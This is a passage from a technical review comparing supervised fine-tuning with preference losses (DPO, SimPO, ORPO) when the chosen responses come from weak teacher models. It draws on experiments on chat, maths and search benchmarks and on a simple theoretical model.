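| DPO | 59.0 | 64.5 | 26.3 | 43.9 | 80.4 |

SFT lowered the average score, while DPO raised it using the same chosen responses. The stronger student lost more from SFT (7.8 points against 3.8), which makes sense if imitation moves both students towards the same weak source. The stronger student's chat score fell by almost two thirds, while its coding score hardly changed. DPO gained only 0.6 points on the 8B model, so the result is better evidence that DPO avoids the damage than that weak pairs are good training data.

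In another experiment, the chosen responses came from the student, Llama 3.1 8B, and the rejected ones from its 3B sibling, so no chosen response could be better than what the student already wrote. SFT on 50,000 of its own responses lowered the student's average from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO raised it to 64.3. DPO with the labels swapped, so that the 3B model's responses were the chosen ones, lowered it to 63.2. The changes are small, but the swap shows that whether DPO raises the score depends on the pairs.

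### Three headings preferred to two

Geng and colleagues also defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, so that they could measure it exactly. Llama 3.2 3B writes 5.9 of these headings on average when asked to include bold sections. They trained the model on 16,384 examples with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings written afterwards |
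|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Three of these runs used chosen responses with three headings, and the results were 4.4, 6.1 and 81.1. What the student learned from DPO depended on the rejected response. It learned to add more headings and produced far more of them than any response in the data.

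Such an overshoot isn't always wanted. The model that wrote 81 headings put almost every word in bold, because nothing in the pairs indicated how many headings are enough. If a wrong chosen response beats the rejected one only by being longer or more confident, DPO could exaggerate that trait in the same way. A supervised term would probably have kept the number of headings closer to three, which is a reason to include one even when the chosen responses are weak. However, imitation can overshoot too, since SFT on nine headings produced 24.6.

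### Training on answers from small Qwen models

The large test began with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had supervised but not preference training. Geng and colleagues kept about 265,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data and replaced the responses, using Qwen 2.5 3B to generate the chosen ones and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones. DPO on these new pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu 3 pairs. SimPO on the new pairs raised it to 62.4.

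The SimPO result matters more here, because SimPO has no reference model and no supervised term. But the chosen responses aren't as weak as the averages suggest. Qwen 3B scores 57.5, about the same as the student, and scores about twice as high on MATH (63.1 against 31.2), so copying it could improve the student's maths. The four benchmarks where Qwen 3B is weaker than the student are a better test.

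| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Student before | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual recall) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 31.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| BigBench Hard (reasoning) | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 61.4 |

If the student had copied Qwen 3B's weaknesses, it should have got worse on these benchmarks, but after SimPO it didn't get worse on any of them. This is direct evidence that training with a reference-free loss and no supervised term need not make a student copy weak answers. The evidence would be stronger if the training prompts resembled the benchmark questions, because a student can't copy mistakes on questions that never come up in training.

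The DPO loss in this experiment averages over tokens, so it differs from SimPO mainly in having a reference model and no margin. The one-point difference between their scores is therefore a rough estimate of how much the reference model helped. This estimate may be too high, because the DPO score is the best of five random seeds and the SimPO score doesn't seem to have been selected that way.

Up to a fifth of the pairs may also be mislabelled. The labels followed the rule that the larger model's response is better, and GPT-4o agreed with that rule on 80.5% of pairs. Retrained with GPT-4o's labels, the DPO student scored 62.9, no better than before. In theory, mislabelled pairs should hurt reference-free losses more, but SimPO still gained 5.2 points here.

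In the clearest case of weak chosen responses, the chosen responses came from Qwen 1.5B and the rejected ones from Qwen 0.5B. The 1.5B model averages 45.8, which is 11.4 points below the student, yet DPO on these pairs raised the student to 59.3. Geng and colleagues didn't try SimPO on them. The gain may come partly from learning not to repeat text until the length limit, which would help any student. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes do this, and the 0.5B model's responses averaged 1,318 tokens, compared with 777 for the 1.5B model's.

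### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a theorem for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that answers yes or no. Each input is a random list of $d$ numbers, treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space, and the true answer depends on which side of a plane the point lies. A model amounts to a direction, and its accuracy is $1 - \theta/180°$, where $\theta$ is the angle in degrees between its direction and the true one.

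Let $u_*$ be the true direction, $u_0$ the student's, and $u_c$ and $u_r$ those of a better and a worse teacher, all with length 1. For every input, the better teacher's answer is the chosen response and the worse teacher's is the rejected one. The loss is $\log p(y_r) - \log p(y_c)$, a stripped-down version of SimPO without the sigmoid. When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing from that input. Averaged over all inputs, the push on the student is

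$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(u_c - u_r)$$

The better teacher's direction is closer to the true one, so this difference always points partly towards the truth, however bad both teachers are. The rest of it comes from their errors. With $\langle a, b\rangle$ for the cosine of the angle between two directions, the theorem's condition for the student to improve at first is equivalent to

$$\langle u_c, u_*\rangle - \langle u_r, u_*\rangle \;>\; \langle u_0, u_*\rangle\,\big(\langle u_c, u_0\rangle - \langle u_r, u_0\rangle\big)$$

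The left side is how much more the better teacher agrees with the truth than the weaker teacher does. The right side grows with how much more the better teacher agrees with the student than the weaker teacher does. The condition fails if the better teacher mostly resembles the student, including in its errors. Geng and colleagues show that this is rare when teachers are drawn at random and the space has many dimensions, because random errors are then almost perpendicular to each other. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs meet the condition when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

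If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the teachers disagree on 44% of inputs, and the worse teacher is right on 39% of those. That means 39% of the informative pairs are mislabelled. The average push still helps, but the student's accuracy only rises from 80% to a peak of 80.2%. Training about twice as long as it takes to reach that peak loses the gain, and training forever leaves the student at 57%, below both teachers. The theorem therefore sets a limit on how long to train.

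### Extending the theorem to a supervised term

The theorem doesn't cover a supervised term, but the same algebra extends to one. If $\theta$ is the student's vector before scaling to length 1, the average push from imitating the better teacher is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,u_c - k\,\theta$$

for some positive number $k$. The second part only shortens the student's vector and doesn't turn it. If the supervised term has weight $\alpha$ and the contrastive term has weight 1, the part of the push that can turn the student is therefore proportional to

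$$(1+\alpha)\,u_c - u_r$$

The supervised term adds a pull of $\alpha u_c$ towards the better teacher's direction, including its errors. On its own, this pull helps at first if $\langle u_c, u_*\rangle > \langle u_0, u_*\rangle\langle u_c, u_0\rangle$. This condition holds for any teacher better than chance whose errors are perpendicular to the student's.

The table compares imitation with the contrastive term for the same student and teachers. In the right-hand column, each teacher's error direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the student's, and the remaining parts of the teachers' errors are unrelated.

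| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the better teacher: peak accuracy | 81.8% | 80% (falls from the first step) |
| Imitating the better teacher: after endless training | 70% | 70% |
| Contrastive term alone: peak accuracy | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Contrastive term alone: after endless training | 57% | 61% |

When a weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, its answers still contain useful information, and briefly imitating them works better than learning from the difference between two teachers. When the teachers share the student's errors, imitation reinforces those errors, while learning from the difference cancels much of what the two teachers have in common. Language models probably share many errors, since they learn from overlapping text. SFT may have hurt Geng and colleagues' students because of shared errors or because it ran too long, and the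 theorem can't be used to determine which.

With shared errors and a contrastive weight of 1, the student still improves on the first step if $\alpha$ is below about 1.4. DPO's contrastive weight starts at 0.05 when $\beta = 0.1$, which would lower the threshold to about 0.07 for one-token answers. In real losses, the contrastive weight also shrinks during training, so a long run with a supervised term would end near the teacher's 70%.

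### ORPO on weak pairs

Geng and colleagues tested SFT, DPO and SimPO, but no loss that combines a contrastive term with a supervised one. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ORPO on the same kind of pairs to train students to answer questions by searching for information over several steps. For 8,000 questions, they paired attempts from two related models and marked the larger model's attempt as preferred. All the source models perform worse than the students. They first tried DPO, which cut the share of correctly formatted attempts from 0.97 to 0.83, and ORPO restored it. The table shows average F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, on seven benchmarks.

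| Source of the pairs | Qwen3 8B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.7 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 50.9 | 49.2 |
| AceSearcher, 7B over 3B | 51.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 1.7B | 52.9 | 51.3 |
| Search-R1, 7B over 3B | 53.7 | 52.3 |

In most of these pairs, both final answers were wrong. ORPO trains the student to imitate the chosen attempts, yet every student improved. SFT on the Qwen3 4B attempts alone made Qwen3 8B worse, so the contrastive term must have more than offset the harm from imitation. A supervised term on weak and mostly wrong responses is evidently not enough to make a student worse overall. It is harder to tell whether the term reduced the gains, because Sun and colleagues don't give an F1 score for a student trained on these pairs without it.

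Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that a higher average score doesn't show. After training on the Search-R1 pairs, Qwen3 8B scored higher, but it checked the information it found in only 5.3% of attempts, down from 57.2%. It adapted its searches in 88.9%, up from 23.6%. The model may have copied the lack of checking from the chosen attempts, or the contrastive term may have exaggerated a difference between the two source models, as with the headings. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often each source model checks.

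*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) includes ORPO and SimPO as baselines, but not CPO. It tests them only on 3B models trained on their own responses rather than a weaker model's, with a reward model picking the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected. Qwen 2.5 3B's average chat score rose from 22.8 to 30.4 with ORPO, 37.8 with DPO and 41.5 with SimPO, the same order as on ordinary preference data.

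The paper's results for SFT are more relevant. SFT on the 3B model's answers lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 35.2 to 23.4. The 3B model was then trained with DPO and generated new answers by contrastive decoding, which favours tokens whose probability DPO had raised. SFT on those answers raised the 7B model's score to 48.0. Plain imitation therefore worked well when the comparison was used to generate the answers instead of in the loss. After DPO, though, the 3B model scored higher than the untrained 7B model, so it was no longer a weak source by this measure.

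### Pairs that help less or do harm

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, in every combination. GPT-4o graded a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student's score after DPO rose with the average quality gap between the paired models until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Pairs in which Qwen 1.5B supplied the chosen responses helped less than expected from their gap, so chosen responses can be too weak even for a purely contrastive loss.

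The student got worse when trained on two datasets in which the preferred responses came from Qwen 72B and the rejected ones from Qwen 32B or 14B. Both responses in these pairs are far better than the student's own, and both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this likelihood displacement taught the student to avoid good behaviour. A supervised term would probably have helped, since SFT on stronger models' responses improved the student.

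Sun and colleagues found another failure with ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to search in a simulated environment. Training Qwen3 8B to prefer the 7B ZeroSearch model's answers over the 3B model's lowered its F1 on one benchmark by 1.3 points. They suspect the two ZeroSearch models were trained on simulations of different difficulty, so the larger one wasn't simply a better version of the smaller one.

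Preference pairs can also pass on a flaw without any imitation. DPO on pairs that prefer Qwen 3B's answers to Qwen 1.5B's made Tülu much easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). Its average resistance on three tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1), so Geng and colleagues suggest that the preference was backwards for this trait. That can be only part of the explanation, because training on Llama 3B over Llama 1B also lowered Tülu's resistance, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1.

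### Chosen quality or quality gap

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion with the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into quality tiers, then separately varied the quality of the chosen response and the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The student scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 before training.

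| | Lower-quality chosen responses | Higher-quality chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 21.3 | 28.4 |
| Large gap | 24.3 | 33.0 |

Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points, and a larger gap between chosen and rejected responses added 3 to 5. The 3 to 5 points overstate the effect of the gap, because the large-gap pairs also had slightly better chosen responses. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones, a larger gap added 0.8 or 1.4 points.

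The two sets of results partly agree, since Geng and colleagues also find that the gap stops mattering once it is wide enough. The papers differ on the quality of the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues find that better ones help up to about the student's own level and add little beyond it. The benchmark may partly explain this difference. AlpacaEval 2 rewards the style of good chat answers, which better chosen responses can supply. On GSM8K, the step from lower to higher quality in the table added only 0.7 points with a large gap and 2.8 with a small one.

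Even Pan and colleagues' worst pairs could improve the student. Training it to prefer responses from the second-lowest tier over those from the lowest raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 25.8 and GSM8K from 76.8 to 79.3. The tiers rank responses only against each other, so even the lower ones may contain answers that the student could learn from. On Open Assistant 2, a dataset of conversations, the same kind of pairs raised AlpacaEval 2 only to 15.2 and cut IFEval from 74.3 to 66.5. Pairs with the best chosen responses also lowered IFEval there, but only to about 72.

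Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, repeated the comparison on mathematical reasoning with Nemotron-8B as the student. SFT on a weak 7B model's solutions made the student worse. DPO with those solutions as the chosen responses and a 3B model's as the rejected ones gave about the same results as DPO on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, sorted with an answer key. They then kept the 3B model's solutions as the rejected responses and took the chosen ones from models of up to 49B parameters. Maths scores hardly changed, while scores in science and coding rose steadily. Better chosen responses also widen the gap between chosen and rejected, so these results can't show whether the quality of the chosen responses or the size of the gap matters more.

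Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited training and flexibility. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, it is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

They take this to mean that the chosen responses set a ceiling on the student's quality. The formula gives exactly $\pi_w$ when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, but a weaker source of rejected responses changes the result. Suppose, for example, two weak models often make the same error, and the student makes it less often.

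| | Right answer | Common error | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Source of chosen responses | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Source of rejected responses | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Student after SFT | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Student after DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Same loss without the reference model | 56% | 28% | 16% |

DPO improves the student even though the chosen response is wrong 70% of the time. The chosen and rejected sources make the common error equally often, so it cancels out of the ratio, and the right answer gains because the chosen source gives it twice as often as the rejected source. SFT makes the student match the chosen source, and adding a supervised term to DPO would move its result toward that source.

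Dropping the reference model matters more here than it did in the three-answer example. The reference model retains what the student had learned before training. Without it, the final policy depends only on the two weak sources, and the student ends at 56%, better than the chosen source but worse than it began. Geng and colleagues' SimPO run did not show this loss, presumably because training at a small learning rate stops long before this end point.

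### What the rejected responses contribute

When Pan and colleagues kept the best chosen responses and varied the rejected ones, AlpacaEval 2 scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. In the headings experiment, changing the rejected response from three headings to two raised the result from 6.1 to 81.1. The results differ because Pan and colleagues' rejected responses were always worse than the chosen ones, so making them even worse didn't change what the model learned from each pair. But in the headings experiment, the model could learn nothing about headings from pairs in which both responses had three.

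Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split DPO's gradient into the part that raises the chosen response and the part that lowers the rejected one. They trained Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback and recorded the finished model's answers to new prompts. They then used the saved checkpoints to calculate whether each part of the gradient was moving the model towards or away from those answers.

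On prompts like those in training, the chosen part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the rejected part had no clear effect. On prompts from another dataset, the chosen part contributed more early in training, but later the rejected part moved the model towards its final answers and the chosen part moved it away. Qwen3 1.7B showed a similar late shift. If this holds more widely, a model may learn some of what it applies to new prompts from the rejected responses. A supervised term strengthens the chosen part, mostly late in training, so it could counteract this. The method measures only movement towards the final answers, not whether those answers were better.

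Lee and colleagues have slight evidence of the same kind. Their student model scored about 57.2 on science questions after training on pairs whose rejected solution was wrong, and about 56.7 when the rejected solution was right, but a gap that small could easily be chance. Whether the chosen solution was correct barely changed either score.

Whether leaving out the supervised term protects the student also depends on where the rejected responses come from. Pan and colleagues prove that when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the student, DPO with a small $\beta$ is close to SFT on the chosen responses with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. This is because raising or lowering the probability of the student's own samples has no effect on average. Common samples come up often but each has a small effect, rare ones come up seldom but each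 has a large effect, and these effects cancel. In their experiment on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for SFT.

Those chosen responses were good, but the proof doesn't depend on their quality. If a weaker model wrote them, DPO would begin by imitating that model, even without a supervised term in the loss. Geng and colleagues avoided this by taking the rejected responses from an even weaker model. If the rejected responses came from the student instead, DPO would lose that protection, and the labels would often be wrong as well.

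## Maths without an answer key: DPO against ORPO

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) directly compared DPO and ORPO on maths problems without an answer key, where weak models also supplied many of the answers. It trained one model on the same unverified pairs with each loss. ORPO did better, and its lead was largest on the harder problems, where more of the chosen responses were probably wrong.

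### Pairs from a vote

Yang and colleagues used Llama2-70b as the student and Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b or Mistral-7b as the weak model. They split the training questions of GSM8K and MATH in half. The weak model learned from one half, with solutions, and then answered the other half, for which the student had only the questions.

In the first stage, the student answered these questions too, with four of the weak model's answers in its prompt as examples. Where the two models reached the same final answer, Yang and colleagues kept both solutions and fine-tuned the student on them. The models rarely agreed on MATH, with Gemma-2b on only 448 of 6,000 questions, so for Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b the researchers added random questions on which the models disagreed.

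The second stage produced the preference pairs. The fine-tuned student answered each question ten times, and its most frequent answer became the pseudo-label if at least six samples gave it. Each pair contained the weak model's solution and one of the student's, selected so that exactly one of the two gave the pseudo-label. That solution was the chosen response, and the other was the rejected one.

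In one question, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has ten. The weak model added 5 to 10 without doubling it and answered 15. The student doubled 10 first and answered 25. The pair therefore has 25 as the preferred answer and 15 as the rejected one, which teaches the student to avoid the weak model's mistake.

Now suppose the student also overlooks "twice" in seven of its ten samples and answers 25 in the other three. The pseudo-label is then 15. The weak model's wrong solution matches it and becomes the chosen response, while a correct solution becomes the rejected one, so the pair is mislabelled. A better weak model wouldn't have prevented this, because the student's vote alone determines which answer the pair favours. If the weak model had answered 25, its correct solution would have been the rejected response, and one of the student's wrong solutions the chosen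 one.

### Scores after DPO and ORPO

The table gives the percentage of test problems that the student solved, with the change from the first stage in brackets.

| Weak model | After first stage | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | | | |
| Llama2-7b | 62.6 | 66.2 (+3.6) | 68.2 (+5.5) |
| Gemma-2b | 56.0 | 64.5 (+8.5) | 63.9 (+7.9) |
| Mistral-7b | 68.4 | 71.0 (+2.6) | 72.2 (+3.8) |
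| **MATH** | | | |
| Llama2-7b | 14.0 | 12.0 (−2.0) | 15.0 (+1.0) |
| Gemma-2b | 14.2 | 11.6 (−2.6) | 16.0 (+1.8) |
| Mistral-7b | 14.8 | 13.4 (−1.4) | 17.0 (+2.2) |

(An appendix swaps the first-stage MATH scores for Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b. That would change the size of the differences but not their signs.)

ORPO's average lead over DPO grew from 0.9 points on GSM8K to 3.7 on MATH, where the labels were worse. If a supervised term did more harm as the labels got worse, the lead should have shrunk.

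The MATH test has only 500 problems, so ORPO's gains there amount to 5, 9 and 11 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, or 8 problems, so it is safer to conclude that ORPO did no visible harm than that it helped. The evidence that ORPO did better than DPO is stronger. ORPO led by 3.0 to 4.4 points with all three weak models, although the comparisons aren't independent because they use the same test problems.

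### How many chosen responses were wrong

Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the second-stage pseudo-labels were wrong. The nearest figures are in an appendix and cover the answers the student trained on in the first stage. On GSM8K, 88% to 92% of these were right. On MATH, 46% were right with Llama2-7b, about 31% with Gemma-2b and 25% with Mistral-7b. The last two figures are low partly because of the added disagreements. The counts imply that about 60% of the answers on which the student agreed with either Gemma-2b or Mistral-7b were right.

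The second stage reuses the same questions. By then the student has trained on the first-stage MATH answers for three passes, so it probably repeats many of them, including wrong ones, often enough to pass the six-in-ten threshold. A reasonable guess is that about half of the chosen responses on MATH were wrong, compared with perhaps one in ten on GSM8K. If so, the supervised term could have been safe on GSM8K because the chosen responses were mostly right, but that would not explain the MATH results.

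A right final answer can also come from faulty reasoning. With Llama2-7b on GSM8K, 90% of the weak model's selected solutions had the right answer, but GPT-4o judged only 73% of a sample to be free of errors.

### Whose errors the student imitates

Plain imitation of wrong answers did work badly in this experiment. Gemma-2b scored 11.6 on MATH. After SFT on all 6,000 of its solutions, about 89% of them wrong, the student scored 10.0, below the model it was imitating. After SFT on just the 644 solutions with right answers, it scored 15.6. (Even the first of these runs taught the student something, since Llama2-70b scored only 7.2 when asked without examples.)

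Which model wrote the solutions mattered as well as how many answers were wrong. The first-stage filter yields two sets of solutions to the same questions with the same final answers, one by the weak model and one by the student, so both sets contain exactly the same share of wrong answers. On GSM8K, SFT on Gemma-2b's set scored 42.9 and SFT on the student's own set scored 59.2, although GPT-4o found almost the same share of error-free solutions in each (73.1% and 73.8%). With Llama2-7b as the weak model, the scores were 53.7 and 61.7, and with Mistral-7b, the best of the weak models at GSM8K, they hardly differed.

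This makes ORPO's results on MATH less surprising. Its supervised term trains the student to imitate either a solution the student wrote or a weak model's solution that reaches the answer the student prefers. The student may already have trained on that weak solution in the first stage. By contrast, SFT on all the weak answers trained the student to imitate thousands of errors that it might never have made.

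Yang and colleagues' accuracy measure could also hide copied errors. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. When the student gives the same wrong answer in at least six of ten samples, greedy decoding will usually give that answer too. The student then already gets the question wrong, so imitating the answer can't lower its score there.

Suppose the student answers the roommates question with 15 in 70% of samples, the correct 25 in 20% and something else in 10%. Training then raises the share of 15 to 90% and shrinks the other two in proportion. Greedy decoding is wrong both before and after, but the chance that at least one of ten samples is right (pass@10) falls from 89% to 50%. Yang and colleagues report pass@10 only for the first-stage models. The ORPO students may therefore have repeated their errors more often than before without changing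 the scores in the table. Those scores would fall only if the errors spread to test problems that the student used to solve.

### What a wrong solution can still teach

A solution with a wrong final answer may contain many correct steps, and later experiments with SFT suggest that these steps can be valuable as training data. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B solve 3,000 maths problems 16 times each and sorted the solutions with an answer key. Student models trained only on wrong solutions reached, on average, 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on right ones.

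Yu and colleagues also tested students on the training problems themselves, which is close to a direct test of copying. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of those problems before training, 34.6% after SFT on wrong solutions to them, and 36.4% after SFT on right solutions. They conclude that the students mainly learn how to structure a long chain of reasoning.

Wrong answers did more harm when the solutions came from a model much smaller than the student. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from smaller models and tested it on MATH problems.

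| Training data | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| 1.5B model, wrong solutions only | 70.2 |
| 1.5B model, all solutions | 71.2 |
| 1.5B model, right solutions only | 79.0 |
| 0.5B model, all solutions | 52.0 |
| 0.5B model, right solutions only | 69.2 |

Wrong solutions from the 1.5B model still helped, but right ones helped nearly twice as much. With the 0.5B model, imitating all the solutions made the student worse than no training at all.

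*Hint Tuning* and *Shape of Thought* also report benefits from wrong solutions. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 collected solutions gave 50.0% on AIME25, a competition test, compared with 43.3% for the 421 correct ones alone. The difference is two problems out of 30, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. *Shape of Thought* (2025) finds that wrong solutions from a stronger model can teach a student more than correct solutions written by people, partly because they contain correct steps and partly because they are closer to what the student would write. The second reason fits the gap between Gemma-2b's solutions and the student's own.

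These findings probably carry over only in part to the pairs in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. When a model attempts a problem 16 times, its wrong solutions can end in several different answers, so imitating them may not teach any single one. When a vote is wrong, however, it selects the one wrong answer that the student already prefers. The Qwen students that gained the most were also base models with much to learn about step-by-step reasoning, whereas Llama2-70b had already been through a round of SFT before it was trained on any pairs.

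### Why DPO lost accuracy on MATH

DPO lost accuracy on MATH. If the supervised term is harmless, that would explain a tie, but not this loss. In a footnote, Yang and colleagues cite earlier reports that DPO does badly on MATH because its loss lacks regularization. DPO does have a reference model, so they presumably mean that its loss does nothing to prevent likelihood displacement.

The best evidence for this comes from Pang and colleagues, who used the chat version of the same 70-billion-parameter model. Their chosen responses matched the answer key. On GSM8K the model scored 55.6 before training, 61.8 after DPO and 73.1 after one round of DPO with a supervised term. The two losses differ only in that term, and the chosen responses became less likely only under plain DPO.

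DPO can also fail on MATH when the labels are right. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, trained four maths models on pairs whose chosen solutions had correct final answers. DPO lowered the MATH score from 28.2 to 24.8 for one model, from 32.6 to 23.4 for another and from 53.9 to 20.0 for a third. The fourth stayed at 51.7. DPO's losses in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* therefore may not be due to wrong chosen responses.

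DPO's success on GSM8K is harder to explain, because in the *Full-Step-DPO* experiments the three models that lost accuracy on MATH lost even more on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues don't report how the probability of their chosen responses changed on either dataset, so displacement remains a plausible explanation that they didn't test.

ORPO doesn't always beat DPO on maths either. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) used single steps from GSM8K's human-written solutions as chosen responses, and made each rejected response by replacing the digits in the step with random ones. After they had tuned each method separately, Falcon2-11B scored 58.9 on GSM8K with DPO and 55.4 with either ORPO or SFT alone.

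The design of these pairs may have favoured DPO. The chosen and rejected steps are identical up to the first changed digit, so the shared text cancels out of the contrastive term and training can focus on the calculation. When two different models write whole solutions, the responses differ in many ways unrelated to which answer is right. A supervised term may help more with such pairs because the comparison is less precise.

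### Tuning and the missing reference model

ORPO also had more chances to do well, because Yang and colleagues tried more settings for it. They list only one setting for DPO, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. For ORPO, they used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and tried three values (0.1, 0.5 and 1.0) of $\beta$, presumably their name for the weight $\lambda$ on the contrastive term. They don't state which data they used to pick the best value.

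If they picked the best ORPO runs by test score, chance alone would give ORPO an advantage. The best of three equally good runs scores about 0.85 standard errors above their average, or up to 1.4 points on this test. That could account for much of ORPO's gain over the first stage on MATH, but for less than half of its lead over DPO. A better setting for DPO might have closed the rest of the gap. They don't report which value of $\lambda$ scored best, so it's unclear how heavily the best ORPO runs relied on imitation.

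ORPO also drops the reference model, which may have reduced how strongly training reinforced confident errors. A reference-free loss puts less weight on pairs where the model already favours the chosen response. That is probably true of most pairs here, because the chosen response gives the student's preferred answer. Training the same student on the same pairs with DPO+NLL would help to separate the effect of dropping the reference model from that of the supervised term.

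### The weak model's part in the gains

On GSM8K, DPO's gains depended on the weak model's solutions. In the Llama2-7b experiment, DPO raised the score by 3.6 points with those solutions, but lowered it by 0.2 when Yang and colleagues took both responses from the student. They argue that without the weak model, each pair only trains the student to prefer its common answer to a rarer one, which it already does. They didn't repeat this test with ORPO.

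When the pairs include the weak model's responses, they resemble those of Geng and colleagues, in which the student learns from the difference between a better and a worse source. The student usually supplies the better response and the weak model the worse one, at least when the weak model is as poor as Gemma-2b, which solved 25% of the GSM8K test problems.

Some of the improvement also only recovers a loss from the first stage. With Gemma-2b on GSM8K, the student scored 60.1 after two rounds of SFT on its own solutions, but 56.0 when the training data also included solutions from the branch that began with Gemma-2b's solutions. Preference training started from the model that scored 56.0, so about half of DPO's 8.5-point gain only returns the student to the score it would have had without imitating Gemma-2b.

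### The age of the models

Llama 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023 and Gemma-2b from early 2024. The student solved about 14% of the MATH problems before preference training, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a tenth of its size, solved 60% before any training on a weaker model's solutions. A vote by a current model would give much more accurate pseudo-labels on MATH, so the MATH results are now more relevant to problems that current models rarely solve.

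In early tests with Llama3-70b, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH helped little or did harm. They moved to OlympicArena, a harder set of science and maths problems, with Llama3-8b-instruct as the weak model. The second stage raised the student's score from 11.8 to 15.7, a gain of 12 problems out of 313. They don't specify whether they used DPO or ORPO for this run.

Later research has often replaced fixed pairs with other kinds of training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with noisy or majority-vote rewards. Llama models learned substantially from such rewards only after SFT on written-out reasoning, and SFT on final answers alone wasn't enough. *Allspark* (2026) describes several recent methods that transfer how training changed a weak model, instead of transferring the model's answers. One of them computes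 the difference between the weak model's token scores before and after that training, adds it to the student's scores, and trains the student to match the result.

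## Majority-vote answers: weighting the supervised term by confidence

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* treats a chosen answer the same whether it won six votes out of ten or all ten. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* proposes a loss, ScPO, that gives close votes less weight in both the supervised term and the preference term. ScPO adapts the DPO+NLL method of Pang and colleagues, who had an answer key, so their results are a baseline for the supervised term's effect when the chosen answers are right.

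### The supervised term with an answer key

Pang and colleagues tested their loss on GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 70B Chat after one round of training.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
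| SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO+NLL | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Adding the supervised term to DPO improved results in all three cases, and running SFT first did not give the same benefit. On MATH, SFT alone gained 4.3 points, compared with 5.2 for DPO+NLL, so most of the DPO+NLL gain may have come from imitation.

Preventing likelihood displacement can't be the whole reason the term helps. Plain DPO made the chosen responses less likely on GSM8K but slightly more likely on ARC-Challenge and MATH, where adding the term still raised the score.

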